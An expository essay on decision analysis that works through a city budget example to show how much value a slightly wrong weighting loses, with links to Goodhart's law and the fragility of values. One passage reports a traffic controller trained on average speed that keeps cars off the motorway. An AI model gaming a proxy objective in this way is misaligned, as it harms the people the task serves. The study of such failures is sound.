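# How much value is lost when value weights are slightly wrong

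## What does it mean to give a value slightly the wrong weight?

Most significant decisions involve several values. A couple looking for a flat, for example, might want both space and a short journey to work. When no option is best on every value, the decision-maker needs a rate at which a gain on one value makes up for a shortfall on another. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, calls this rate a value trade-off. Decision analysts, who build explicit models of such choices, express these rates as weights, with one number for each value.

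Weights are rarely exact. People give different numbers when an analyst rewords the question, and a machine that learns an objective from human choices ends up with estimates of the weights. Suppose a decision-maker cares about all the right things, but about one of them a little too much and another a little too little. How much worse is the outcome, judged by the correct weights? This question comes up in public spending, investment and the design of AI systems. It also bears on the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful agent whose values were nearly right might still bring about a world with little of worth in it.

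### A city with two things to pay for

Suppose a city has a budget of 100 to divide between clinics and parks. These are its two attributes, an attribute being one of the things an objective values, together with a scale for measuring it. The scale here is money spent. (What residents care about in the end is health and recreation, and spending stands in for both.) Write x₁ for the amount that goes to clinics and x₂ for the amount that goes to parks. A value function u turns each amount into a score, and a value weight w fixes how much one unit of that score counts in the total:

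V = w₁u₁(x₁) + w₂u₂(x₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

With more attributes, the total is the sum of all the terms wᵢuᵢ(xᵢ), and the weights again sum to 1 by convention. Doubling every weight would not change the ranking of the options, so only the ratios between weights matter, but fixing the sum makes two sets of weights easy to compare. British civil servants can learn this formula from the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), and the academic literature uses it in much the same notation.

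The value function accounts for the fact that the hundredth unit of something seldom does as much good as the first. In the civil service guide's example of a crisis call centre, raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value on a scale from 0 to 100, while going from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. A single number γ, called the curvature, can describe how fast these diminishing returns set in if the value of one more unit of spending is proportional to 1/x^γ, where x is the amount already spent. With γ = 0, every unit adds the same amount and the value function is linear. With γ = 1, doubling the spending halves the value of the next unit, and the value function is the logarithm, ln x.

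Suppose the value of each service is the logarithm of the money spent on it, and the right weights are 0.6 for clinics and 0.4 for parks. The true objective, the total by which the outcome ought to be judged, is then 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂. One more unit of money would add 0.6/x₁ to this total if spent on clinics and 0.4/x₂ if spent on parks. Moving money towards the service with the larger gain raises the total, so the best split is where the gains are equal, at 60 for clinics and 40 for parks. With logarithmic value, the best budget shares are therefore the same as the weights.

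The trade-off frontier is the set of outcomes in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Here it consists of all the splits that use up the budget, from 100 and 0 to 0 and 100. In money the frontier is a straight line, since each unit taken from parks adds a unit to clinics. On a plot of the two value scores it bows outwards, because taking the first units from a well-funded service lowers its score only a little, while taking the last ones lowers it a lot.

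An optimiser, which may be a council, a consultant or a computer program, picks the outcome that scores highest on its own objective. If its weights for clinics and parks are 0.5 and 0.5, each is off by 0.1, and it splits the money 50 to 50. At that split, one more unit would truly be worth 0.012 for clinics and 0.008 for parks, so some of the parks money should go to clinics. The loss is the true value of the best attainable outcome minus the true value of the outcome the optimiser picks. Technical writers mostly call this regret. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, call it "loss of value" and advise an analyst with incomplete information about the weights to look at the largest loss a choice could entail.

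Both terms in that subtraction use the true weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the British Treasury's handbook on appraising public spending, contains a worked example with four policy options and four criteria. Under the original weights, option A scores 85 and option C 78.5. Raising the weight of the second criterion from 50 to 60 per cent and cutting two others by 5 percentage points each puts C ahead of A, by 83 to 82.5. If the original weights were the true ones, an optimiser using the revised weights would calculate that C was half a point better, pick it, and lose 6.5 points. If the revised weights were the true ones and the optimiser used the originals, the weight error would be the same size, but it would pick A and lose only half a point.

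Adding up separate scores makes sense only if the worth of a change in one attribute does not depend on the level of the others, which is not always the case. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) state the exact conditions in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. If parks did more good in a town whose clinics kept people fit enough to use them, the formula would be wrong whatever the weights. According to the Government Analysis Function, the warning sign in practice is that someone asked about one criterion says "it depends" on another.

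The other assumption is that true weights exist. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model a person who holds several priorities, each with its own authority, and who may have no settled answer when they conflict. Their example is a runaway trolley that will hit either a thousand strangers or the person's mother. A weighted sum always produces an answer, whether or not the person has one. For someone like that, there is at best a range of acceptable weights, so a small enough difference in weight may not be an error.

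### In what units to state the loss

If the city uses equal weights, the loss is 0.6 ln(60/50) + 0.4 ln(40/50), or about 0.020. The size of this number depends on the scale used to measure value. Suppose for now that neither service can go below 10, so each receives between 10 and 90, and rescale the scores so that 10 counts as 0 points and 90 as 100 points. The best split then scores 74.2 and the equal split 73.2, a loss of 0.9 points (calculated before rounding). Multiplying a value function by a positive constant multiplies the loss by the same constant but doesn't change any of the city's choices.

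Dividing the loss by the best attainable value gives a percentage that stays the same when the scale is stretched. This is the natural measure where zero has a plain meaning, as with lives saved or money earned. But value scores usually have an arbitrary zero as well as an arbitrary unit. The Government Analysis Function warns readers of its charts that only differences between scores carry information, and that it would be "entirely incorrect" to conclude that one option has twice the benefit of another. In the city example, the loss is 1.2 per cent of the best value on the 100-point scale, but 0.5 per cent on the raw logarithmic scale, whose zero lies at a spending of 1. A percentage loss is therefore informative only alongside a statement of what counts as zero, such as the worst attainable outcome.

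The resource-equivalent loss avoids both problems. It is the share of the budget that, if removed, would reduce true value as much as the error does. A city with the right weights and a budget of 98 would spend 58.8 on clinics and 39.2 on parks, and would do as well, to within rounding, as the city that splits 100 equally. The error is therefore equivalent to losing 2 per cent of the budget. This figure is the same on every value scale, because stretching or shifting the scores does not change which situations are equally good. The loss is 2 per cent when each weight is off by 0.1 because, under diminishing returns, the loss shrinks with the square of the error. The measure needs a budget or some other resource that can grow and shrink. Where there is none, the fallback is to report the loss as a share of value, measured from a stated zero.

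### A weight needs a unit and a range

A weight of 0.6 on clinics is a definite claim only if we know how much of clinics is being compared with how much of parks. "Clinics matter more than parks" leaves those amounts out. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, describe weights as "exchange rates", and an exchange rate is useless to someone who doesn't know which currencies it converts.

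The meaning of a weight depends first on the units. *OptArgus* (2026), which presents a system for finding mistakes in optimisation models written by language models, describes a planner who measures cost in money and emissions in tons and gives each a weight of 1. These weights treat a ton of emissions as exactly as bad as one unit of money, although they look even-handed. If the planner had measured emissions in kilograms, the same weights would have made emissions a thousand times as important. Badly chosen units can therefore do a great deal of damage even when nobody has changed their mind about what matters.

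An attribute's weight should also depend on its achievable range, the gap between the lowest and highest scores it can reach in the situation at hand. The Treasury supplement gives the example of buying a family car. If all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety doesn't help tell them apart. It should then get a low weight on scores that run from the worst car to the best, even though most buyers would call it very important. Analysts therefore use swing weights, which measure how much it is worth to move an attribute from its worst to its best attainable level, compared with the same full swing in the other attributes.

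In the city, where each service can receive from 10 to 90, the two swings cover the same range of the same curve, and the swing weights are still 0.6 for clinics and 0.4 for parks. Suppose the city then signs contracts that commit it to spending at least 30 on parks. Parks can now range from 30 to 90 and clinics from 10 to 70. Measured in logarithms, the swing in parks has shrunk by half and the swing in clinics by much less, so the correct swing weights become 0.27 for parks and 0.73 for clinics. Nobody's opinion of parks has changed, and the best split is still 40 for parks and 60 for clinics. A council that rescaled its scores to the new ranges but kept the old weight of 0.4, reasoning that parks are as important as ever, would spend 54 on parks.

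People do make this mistake. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges they showed to subjects, who adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared methods in two experiments. Weights from direct questions about importance did not change with the range, and swing weights changed too little. Morton and Fasolo call direct importance questions meaningless and say they refuse to answer them.

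In another method, the trade-off procedure, both services start at 10 and the respondent says how far clinics would have to rise to be worth as much as raising parks to 90. With the true weights the answer is about 43, because that rise covers two thirds of the clinics scale and the parks weight, 0.4, is two thirds of the clinics weight, 0.6. But the respondent has to work upwards from the bottom of the scale, and people who adjust from a starting point tend to stop too soon. Sun and colleagues tested 336 participants and found that this anchoring had a significant effect on the weights. If a respondent stopped at 38 instead of 43, the clinics weight would come out as 0.62. Analysts should expect slightly wrong weights of this sort even from careful work.

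### Four mistakes that are not weight errors

A weight error, strictly, is the difference between the optimiser's weight and the true weight when everything else in the objective is right: the same attributes, valued in the same functional form. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, who trained AI agents on deliberately faulty objectives, draw the line in nearly the same place. They speak of misweighting when the faulty and the true objective capture the same desiderata but differ on their relative importance. An objective can go wrong in at least four other ways, and conclusions about weight errors do not automatically carry over to them. For the city, whose true objective is 0.6 ln x₁ + 0.4 ln x₂, the five kinds look like this:

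| Kind of error | What the optimiser maximises instead |
|---|---|
| Weight error | 0.5 ln x₁ + 0.5 ln x₂ |
| Leaving a value out | ln x₁ |
| Reversing a sign | 0.6 ln x₁ − 0.4 ln x₂ |
| Misjudging how fast returns diminish | 0.6 x₁ + 0.4 x₂ |
| Misjudging what the attribute is | 0.6 ln(number of clinic visits) + 0.4 ln x₂ |

These categories overlap somewhat. Leaving parks out gives them a weight of zero, and reversing a sign puts a weight on the wrong side of zero, so both could be called very large weight errors. They are worth naming separately because they have different causes, forgetting an attribute or misreading which end of a scale is good, and because no one would call either one a slightly wrong weight. The fourth row is a common shortcut. The "light touch" version of the method in the Treasury supplement treats each extra unit of measured performance as equally desirable, and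 leaves diminishing returns to the full version.

Misjudging the attribute is the hardest of the four to notice, since the objective seems to contain everything it should. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues replaced the goal of short commutes with high average speed, which sounds like the same thing. But a controller can raise the average speed by keeping a few cars from ever joining the motorway, which prevents the people in them from getting to work. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a version that looks like a small weight error on paper. Its objective mixes a fraction β of what a situation promises for later into the measure of how good the situation is in itself, as if the city counted money in reserve as a benefit on top of the clinics it will one day pay for. β sits where a weight would sit in the formula, and it can be as small as one likes. But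 it multiplies something that has no value in itself under the true objective, so making β small is not the same as getting a weight nearly right.

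## How much does a small weight error cost when returns diminish?

If an optimiser's only mistake is in its weights, there is a ceiling on how much value it can lose. It picks the outcome that scores highest by its own weights, so if it passes over the truly best outcome, it must rate its own choice at least as highly. Slightly wrong weights can produce that ranking when the two outcomes are close in true value, or when they score very differently on the individual values being weighed.

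### The weight error times the shift in scores

Write w for the true weights and w′ for the optimiser's weights. Write s for the scores of the truly best outcome and s′ for the scores of the outcome the optimiser picks. The expression w·s stands for the weighted total, in which each weight multiplies its score and the results are added up. The proof takes three lines:

1. The loss is w·s − w·s′.
2. The optimiser prefers its own choice by its own weights, so w′·s′ − w′·s is zero or more.
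3. Adding the amount in line 2 to the loss cannot make it smaller, so the loss is at most (w′ − w)·(s′ − s).

The loss therefore never exceeds the weight error multiplied by the shift in scores, added up across the goals. In the city, the true weights are 0.6 for clinics and 0.4 for parks, but the optimiser uses 0.5 for each. The weight on clinics is 0.1 too low, and the clinics score falls by 0.182, from ln 60 to ln 50. The weight on parks is 0.1 too high, and the parks score rises by 0.223, from ln 40 to ln 50. The upper limit on the loss is 0.0182 + 0.0223 = 0.0405, and the actual loss is 0.0201.

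The loss is about half the ceiling because the ceiling is the sum of two losses of similar size. The other loss, shown in line 2, is the 0.0204 a city would lose by making the opposite mistake, using weights of 0.6 and 0.4 when the true weights were 0.5 and 0.5. The ceiling is also the sum of two losses for the four policy options in the Treasury supplement, where one mistake lost 6.5 points and the opposite mistake lost 0.5. The ceiling there is 7 points for either mistake, which is nearly exact for the first but far too high for the second.

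Aldridge (2026), in *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance*, proves this inequality for a planner who acts on predicted costs and then faces the actual ones. The proof doesn't require the options to form a continuous range, so it also covers choices between whole projects. Aldridge also gives an exact formula for the loss. As the weights move steadily from the optimiser's values to the true ones, the best choice can shift away from the one the optimiser made. The loss is the weight error times the average shift over the whole path. If the best choice moves at a constant rate, the average shift is half the final one, so the loss is half the ceiling. If the best choice moves only near the end, the loss is less than half the ceiling.

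### A cruder bound

Another bound requires no knowledge of the weights. If the optimiser's objective is within ε of the true objective at every possible outcome, the true value of the outcome it chooses is at most 2ε below that of the best outcome. The loss can reach 2ε when the optimiser's objective is ε too low for the best outcome and ε too high for the chosen one.

Some people who write about AI alignment use this bound to explain Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimises for it. They argue that if a measure were close to the real goal everywhere, optimising it would do almost no harm. So when optimising a measure has gone badly, the measure must have been far from the goal somewhere, usually because it failed to generalise to situations that nobody had considered when choosing it.

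The argument is valid, but "within ε everywhere" is a demanding condition, even for a small weight error. Suppose each service in the city receives between 10 and 90, and scores run from 0 to 100 points. If parks get 90 and clinics get 10, the true total is 40 points and the optimiser's total is 50. No other split produces a larger gap, so ε is 10 points and the bound allows a loss of 20. The actual loss is 0.9 points. Without the floor of 10 there is no bound, because the logarithm falls without limit as spending approaches zero, and the gap between the two objectives grows without limit. Yet the city still picks 50 and 50 and loses only 0.020 on the logarithmic scale. The 2ε bound is loose because ε depends on splits that the city would not choose under either set of weights.

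Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a tighter bound. Undervaluing good options does little harm as long as the optimiser values at least one of them about right. Overvaluing even one bad option is more dangerous, because the optimiser may choose it. Their bound adds the largest overvaluation of any option to the amount by which the true value of the best option exceeds the highest score the optimiser gives to any option. In the city these are 10 points and 0.9 points, so the bound is 10.9 instead of 20. They wanted to explain why AI agents that learn from a fixed set of records often choose badly. The records contain little information about most courses of action, so some of these will look much better than they are. By contrast, a city that puts a little too much weight on parks overvalues only splits that are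 heavy on parks, and by an amount anyone can calculate.

### The gap between a curve and its tangent

A graph can show the loss, with the weight on clinics along the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and the weighted total on the vertical axis. Parks get the rest of the weight. Each possible split of the budget gives a straight line, because shifting weight from parks to clinics changes that split's total at a constant rate. The best attainable total at each weight is the highest of these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning it bends upwards.

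An optimiser with the wrong weight picks the split whose line touches the curve at that weight. If the true weight is different, the city gets the total on that line, while the best attainable total is on the curve. The loss is the vertical gap between them. The line for the city's equal split is flat at ln 50, or 3.912, because both services get the same amount, so their weights don't affect the total. At the true weight of 0.6, the curve is at 3.932, so the loss is 0.020, as before.

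Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, prove this for robots that balance several costs, such as journey length and passenger discomfort. Since a robot minimises costs, their curve bends downwards and the tangent lies above it, but the gap is again the loss. They wanted to calculate a few paths in advance so that one would be close to optimal for any user's weights. When they spaced the weights evenly, many of the paths were nearly the same. The curve is almost straight in such a stretch, so a weight error there causes almost no loss, while an error of the same size causes more where the curve bends sharply.

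Where the curve is smooth, the gap between it and its tangent grows with the square of the distance from the point of contact, as long as that distance is small. At a kink, the gap between the curve and the line grows faster, in proportion to the distance. Kinks occur at weights where the best choice jumps from one outcome to another.

### Why the loss shrinks with the square of the error

The city's budget also shows why the loss grows with the square of the error. At the best split of 60 and 40, one more unit of money adds 0.01 to the total whichever service receives it, so moving the first unit from clinics to parks loses almost nothing. The loss per unit grows as clinics become short of money and parks get more than they can use well. At a 50/50 split, a unit adds 0.012 in clinics and 0.008 in parks, so the last unit moved loses 0.004. The average loss over the 10 units is 0.002, for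 a total of 0.020.

If the optimiser's weights had been 0.55 and 0.45, only 5 units would have moved, and moving the last one would have lost about 0.002 in value. Half as many units with half the average loss make a quarter of the total loss, and the exact figure is 0.0051. The loss is second-order, meaning that it is proportional to the square of the error. The ceiling supports the same conclusion, because the loss is at most the error times the shift, and the shift is roughly proportional to the error when returns diminish smoothly.

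To see why the shift is proportional, suppose that true value falls by at least kd²/2 when the choice moves a distance d from the best one, where k is positive, and that the gap between the optimiser's objective and the true one changes by at most e per unit of distance. By the reasoning behind the ceiling, the loss is at most e × d. Since the loss is also at least kd²/2, d is at most 2e/k, and so the loss is at most 2e²/k. *Non-existence of perturbed solutions under a second-order sufficient condition* (2022) contains this bound on the distance for problems with a finite number of variables to choose. *Let data talk* (2023) relies on a more general lemma by Bonnans and Shapiro, which also assumes that value falls off at least quadratically and that the error changes gradually from one outcome to the next.

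At an interior optimum, where every attribute gets something and no constraint stands in the way of a small move, the calculation can be more exact. The first derivative of true value is zero there, since otherwise a small move in one direction would improve on the best outcome. What remains is the second derivative, which measures how quickly value falls on either side. With several things to choose, the second derivatives form a table called the Hessian, which describes how steeply value falls in each direction. Let H be the Hessian with its signs reversed, so that a larger number means a steeper fall, and let g be the push, meaning the slope of the optimiser's objective at the truly best outcome. The optimiser keeps moving until the falling true value cancels the push. So

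shift ≈ H⁻¹g, and loss ≈ ½ g·H⁻¹g.

*Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) proves the approximation for the shift and shows that its error is of the order of the push squared. The city chooses only how much goes to clinics, so H and g are single numbers. The push, g, is 0.1/60 + 0.1/40, or 0.00417 in the direction of parks. The steepness, H, is 0.6/60² + 0.4/40², or 0.000417. Dividing the push by the steepness gives a shift of 10 units, which is exactly right. The approximate loss is 0.0208, and the true loss is 0.0201.

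This result is closely related to the envelope theorem in economics. When a true weight changes, the best attainable total changes both because the scores count differently and because the best choice moves. By the theorem, moving to the new best choice adds nothing to first order, because value is flat around the optimum. An optimiser that keeps using the old weight misses only the gain from moving, so its loss is also zero to first order.

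People sometimes cite this flatness as a reason to doubt that small mistakes in values are disastrous. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research agenda for studying how values fare under strong optimisation, concedes that small changes usually have small effects when the objective is smooth and convex. Its counterexample is a minus sign in front of the whole objective, a small change to the specification that produces the worst possible outcome. Flipping the sign is a different kind of error from getting a weight slightly wrong, so the counterexample doesn't conflict with the result here.

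### Steep and flat directions

With more than two services, the loss depends on which services the money moves between. Suppose the city also runs libraries, and the true weights are 0.6 for clinics, 0.3 for parks and 0.1 for libraries. The best budget then gives them 60, 30 and 10 units. Moving 5 units from clinics to parks loses as much value as cutting the total budget by 0.6 per cent. Moving 5 units from libraries to clinics is equivalent to a 2.1 per cent cut, because it halves the libraries' budget.

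A toy model from the debate about fragile values gives a general test for when a wrong objective does much harm. It expands the true objective to second order around the best outcome to find the directions in which value falls steeply and those in which it hardly falls. If the constraints allow only outcomes in the flat directions near the best one, those outcomes are all nearly as good, and a wrong objective can't do much harm by choosing among them. If the constraints also allow movement in the steep directions, an objective that pushes the outcome that way loses much of the value. The model is only a sketch, and it describes only outcomes close to the best one.

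It also takes the size of the shift as given, whereas a weight error determines the size of the push. Steepness is in the denominator of the loss formula, so if a direction is half as steep, the same push moves the outcome twice as far and doubles the loss. Flatness therefore reduces the loss from a shift of fixed size but increases the loss from a push of fixed size, at least until the outcome reaches a constraint.

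### The logarithmic case in full

With logarithmic value and any number of attributes, the exact loss has a simple formula. As in the city, each attribute's best share of the budget equals its true weight, while the optimiser spends according to its own weights. If the budget is B, the best attainable total is the sum of wᵢ ln(Bwᵢ), and the optimiser's choice is truly worth the sum of wᵢ ln(Bwᵢ′). The budget cancels when one total is subtracted from the other:

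loss = w₁ ln(w₁/w₁′) + w₂ ln(w₂/w₂′) + … + wₙ ln(wₙ/wₙ′).

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true weights and the optimiser's weights, a standard measure in information theory of how far one set of shares is from another. It is zero only if the two sets are the same.

Gamblers have long known a version of this. Suppose someone spreads all her money over the horses in a race and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over many races. Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister (2019), in *Gambling and Rényi Divergence*, restate Kelly's classic answer that, whatever the odds, the share of her money she bets on each horse should equal its probability of winning. If she bets according to wrong probabilities, her growth rate falls by the divergence between the true probabilities and her bets. The true probabilities correspond to the true weights, and her bets to the city's spending.

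The loss converts easily into a share of the budget. Since the weights add up to 1, cutting the budget by a fraction r lowers the total by −ln(1 − r). The resource-equivalent loss is therefore 1 − e^(−loss), which is almost the same number as the loss when the loss is small. For a city whose true weights are 0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives:

| Weights the optimiser uses | Resource-equivalent loss |
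|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.0% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 8.3% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 40% |

An error of 0.1 is ten times as large as an error of 0.01 but loses a hundred times as much value. Doubling the error to 0.2 roughly quadruples the loss. In the last row the error is no longer small, and the loss is greater than the 32 per cent that the rule of squares predicts.

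Losses need not pile up when there are many values and all the weights are wrong. Suppose there are ten attributes with true weights of 0.1 each, and the optimiser uses 0.12 for five of them and 0.08 for the other five. Every weight is off by 20 per cent. The loss is 0.5 ln(0.1/0.12) + 0.5 ln(0.1/0.08), or 0.0204, which again comes to 2.0 per cent of the budget. The city loses the same share when it uses 0.6 and 0.4 in place of 0.5 and 0.5, where both weights are also off by 20 per cent.

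For small errors, the loss is about half the average squared percentage error, weighted by the attributes' true weights. If every weight is off by 20 per cent, the loss is about 2 per cent (half of 0.2 squared), whether there are two weights or a thousand. Because the loss depends on the size of each error relative to the weight, getting the libraries' weight wrong lost a lot of value. An error of 0.05 is half of a weight of 0.1 but only a twelfth of a weight of 0.6.

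### What happens when returns diminish faster or more slowly

Logarithmic returns are one kind of diminishing returns, with curvature γ = 1. For other values of γ, one more unit for attribute i is worth wᵢ/xᵢ^γ, and setting these values equal across attributes makes spending proportional to wᵢ^(1/γ). An optimiser that gives clinics a weight of 0.6 and parks a weight of 0.4 therefore spends 1.5^(1/γ) times as much on clinics as on parks. That is 1.5 times as much at γ = 1, but 7.6 times as much at γ = 0.2, where returns diminish so slowly that a small difference in weight leads to a very unequal budget.

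Bleuler and colleagues also cover these cases. Their gambler has a parameter β, which corresponds to 1 − γ, and when every horse has equal odds, the best bets follow the same rule as the city's spending. The loss is then the Rényi divergence of order γ between the best shares and the actual ones, which reduces to the Kullback–Leibler divergence at γ = 1. *Characterisation of quantum betting tasks in terms of Arimoto mutual information* (2021) restates the theorem in terms of the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum worth as much as the bet. For the city, this is the evenly split budget worth as much as the actual spending, so the loss can again be expressed as a share of the budget.

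The next table holds the error fixed, with true weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an optimiser that uses 0.6 and 0.4:

| Curvature γ | Spending on clinics and parks | Resource-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 and 45 | 1.0% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 60 and 40 | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 69 and 31 | 3.8% |
| 0.2 | 88 and 12 | 6.9% |
| 0.15 | 94 and 6 | 7.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.97 and 0.03 | 3.6% |
| 0 (linear) | 100 and 0 | 0% |

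As returns diminish more slowly, the loss rises to a peak of a little over 7 per cent near γ = 0.15, then falls to zero. This is because a lower γ moves the optimiser further from the equal split but also makes an unequal split less harmful, since extra money keeps most of its value even in a service that already has plenty.

As long as the shift is moderate, lowering γ increases the loss. The size of the shift is roughly proportional to 1/γ, and the loss is roughly proportional to γ times the square of that size, so the loss is about 2 per cent divided by γ. This formula gives 1 per cent at γ = 2 and 4 per cent at γ = 0.5, close to the figures in the table. At γ = 0.05 it gives 40 per cent, which is far too high, because the city can't spend more than its whole budget on clinics. Once nearly everything goes to clinics, the shift stops growing but the harm from an unequal split keeps falling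 as γ falls, so the loss is roughly 70 per cent times γ. The two approximations are equal at about γ = 0.17, close to where the loss actually peaks.

The loss in the last row is zero because the true weights are tied. If clinics and parks are equally valuable and returns are constant, every way of dividing the money is worth the same, so the optimiser loses nothing by spending it all on clinics. If returns were constant but the true weights differed, spending it all on the wrong option would lose value.

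The loss also approaches zero as γ grows very large, because the optimiser's choice then stops depending on the weights. Bleuler and colleagues show that in this limit their gambler ignores the probabilities and arranges her bets so that she gets the same payout whichever horse wins.

For any fixed γ above zero, the loss eventually shrinks with the square of the error, but the weaker the diminishing returns, the smaller the error has to be before that happens. If the optimiser uses 0.51 and 0.49, the loss is 0.02 per cent in the logarithmic case but about 0.7 per cent at γ = 0.015. An error one tenth the size has reduced the highest possible loss from 7.2 per cent to about a tenth of that, not a hundredth. Someone who knows that returns diminish, but not how fast, can therefore count only on the highest possible loss shrinking in proportion to the error, though in this example even the highest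 loss is modest.

### The conditions for a second-order loss

The derivation assumed an interior optimum. Suppose a contract obliges the city, whose true weights are again 0.6 and 0.4, to spend at least 70 on clinics. Its best option is then to spend 70 on clinics and 30 on parks, though an extra unit of money would be worth more in parks. Any optimiser that puts a weight of 0.7 or less on clinics chooses the same split, so an error within that limit loses no value. But an optimiser with a weight of 0.75 moves a further 5 units to clinics, and even the first of them causes a significant loss. The total loss is 0.032, about six times the loss from a 5-unit shift away from the unconstrained optimum. When the best allowed choice is at the limit of a constraint, small errors often lose nothing, while larger ones lose more than the rule of squares would suggest.

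The result also depends on true value falling smoothly on all sides of a single best outcome. If two separate peaks are nearly equal in height, a tiny error can move the optimiser from one to the other, by a distance unrelated to the size of the error. A straight trade-off frontier allows similar jumps. However, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, show that the loss averaged over many varied decisions can still be second-order, because few of them fall close to a switching point. In all these cases, the loss is still at most the error times the shift, but the shift no longer shrinks with the error.

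Finally, the optimiser has to use the correct rate of diminishing returns. In each row of the curvature table, it used the true γ, which was the same for clinics and parks. An optimiser with perfect weights of 0.6 and 0.4 that treated logarithmic value as linear would spend the entire budget on clinics, leaving none for parks.

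## When does a small error send the outcome to the opposite extreme?

Suppose returns did not diminish, so that every unit of money spent on clinics or parks did as much good as the one before. The city's true objective would be 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂. Moving one unit from parks to clinics would always add 0.2 to the total, so the city should keep moving money until parks have nothing. An optimiser with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would calculate a gain of 0.1 per unit, but it would also give everything to clinics, as would one with weights of 0.51 and 0.49. With weights of 0.49 and 0.51, the optimiser would calculate a loss from moving money to clinics, so it would give the whole budget to parks.

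If the attributes have different prices, the choice depends on each attribute's weight divided by its price. Suppose a unit of clinic care costs 1.5 times as much as a unit of parkland. At a clinics weight of 0.6, the price of a unit of parkland buys 0.6/1.5 = 0.4 of value in clinics or 0.4 in parks, so the switching point is 0.6 instead of 0.5. With more than two attributes, the one with the highest ratio of weight to price gets the whole budget, and weight errors don't change the allocation until another attribute has the highest ratio.

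A thought experiment about Goodhart's law has the same structure. A robot stands in a row of three squares, and each turn it can stay put or move one square. One possible reward gives 1 point for every turn in the left square, and the other gives 1 point for every turn in the right square. The robot assigns a 50.1 per cent probability to the left reward being correct and 49.9 per cent to the right. To maximise its expected reward, it goes left and stays there for ever, so the right reward has no influence on its behaviour despite being almost as likely to be correct.

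This behavior is hard to improve on, though it looks like a malfunction. A robot that went back and forth would waste turns in the middle square, where it collects neither reward. Someone who cared only about the right reward, and did not yet know which of the two would turn out likelier, could accept the rule "find the likelier reward and stay with it". The rule would give her an even chance of getting all of the reward she cared about, while going back and forth would certainly give her less than half of it.

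### A straight frontier

On a graph with the clinics score on the horizontal axis and the parks score on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. If you slide a ruler at that slope away from the origin, the last attainable outcome it touches has the highest total, so the optimiser chooses it. A weight error tilts the ruler, which can make the chosen outcome jump.

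If the frontier is rounded, like a quarter of a circle, tilting the ruler slightly moves the point of contact a short way along the curve. If the frontier is a straight line from one axis to the other, the ruler touches only one end until it tilts enough to lie flat along the whole frontier. At that slope, every outcome on the frontier is equally good. Any further tilt, however slight, leaves the ruler touching only the other end.

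According to the discussion of the robot, the general lesson from these two pictures is that small errors have small effects when the frontier is rounded but tend to send the outcome to one end or the other when it is flat. Flat frontiers, on this account, should occur mostly where goals are antagonistic, such as keeping people happy and the negative utilitarian goal of minimising suffering, and less often where goals merely compete for resources. But competition for resources is enough to make the frontier flat if returns are constant. Clinics and parks, for example, are not antagonistic, yet their frontier is perfectly flat in the linear case.

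### A frontier that is almost straight

Returns are rarely exactly constant, so the case where they diminish slightly also matters. Suppose a city's clinics and parks already have buildings and land worth 950 units each, the city has 100 new units to spend, and the value of each service is the logarithm of its old and new resources combined. Spending the whole budget on one service lowers the value of its next unit by less than 10 per cent. On the plot, the frontier is a shallow arc that stops abruptly at both ends, where one service gets all the new money.

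The best choice is to bring each service's share of the 2,000 units as close to its weight as the new money allows. A weight of 0.5 for clinics splits the new money equally, and each further 0.01 moves another 20 units to clinics. Clinics get all the new money at 0.525 and none at 0.475. Beyond those limits the optimum is a corner solution, so moving the weight further out doesn't change the split. The split changes continuously between the limits, but a change of 0.05 in the weight is enough to move all the new money from one service to the other.

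The curvature table showed the same effect at γ = 0.2, where weights of 0.6 and 0.4 already send 88 per cent of the money to clinics. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, explain that each weight selects the point where the frontier has the matching slope. Along a nearly straight stretch the slope hardly changes, so a small change in the weights moves the outcome a long way, and evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced outcomes.

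Weakly diminishing returns prevent a corner solution only if the budget is large enough for further spending on the favoured attribute to become worth less than spending on the neglected one. In a variant of the thought experiment, a turn in a square where the robot has already spent n turns is worth 1/(log n + 1). This value falls slowly, so the thousandth turn is still worth about an eighth of the first, and the millionth about a fifteenth. The best policy is now to keep returning to both squares for ever, as long as neither probability is zero, because the robot never runs out of turns and the favoured square must eventually become worth less than the neglected one. The city runs out of money before its favoured attribute reaches that point.

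### A frontier that bends inwards

Some projects do little good until they are nearly complete. Suppose two services share 100 units of money, and each service's score is its spending squared, divided by 100. Spending 50 units on a service then earns 25 points, and spending 100 earns 100. An even split scores 25 on both attributes, far below the 50 on both at the midpoint of a straight line between the two extremes. The frontier therefore curves towards the origin, and a ruler moved in from outside touches it only at its two ends.

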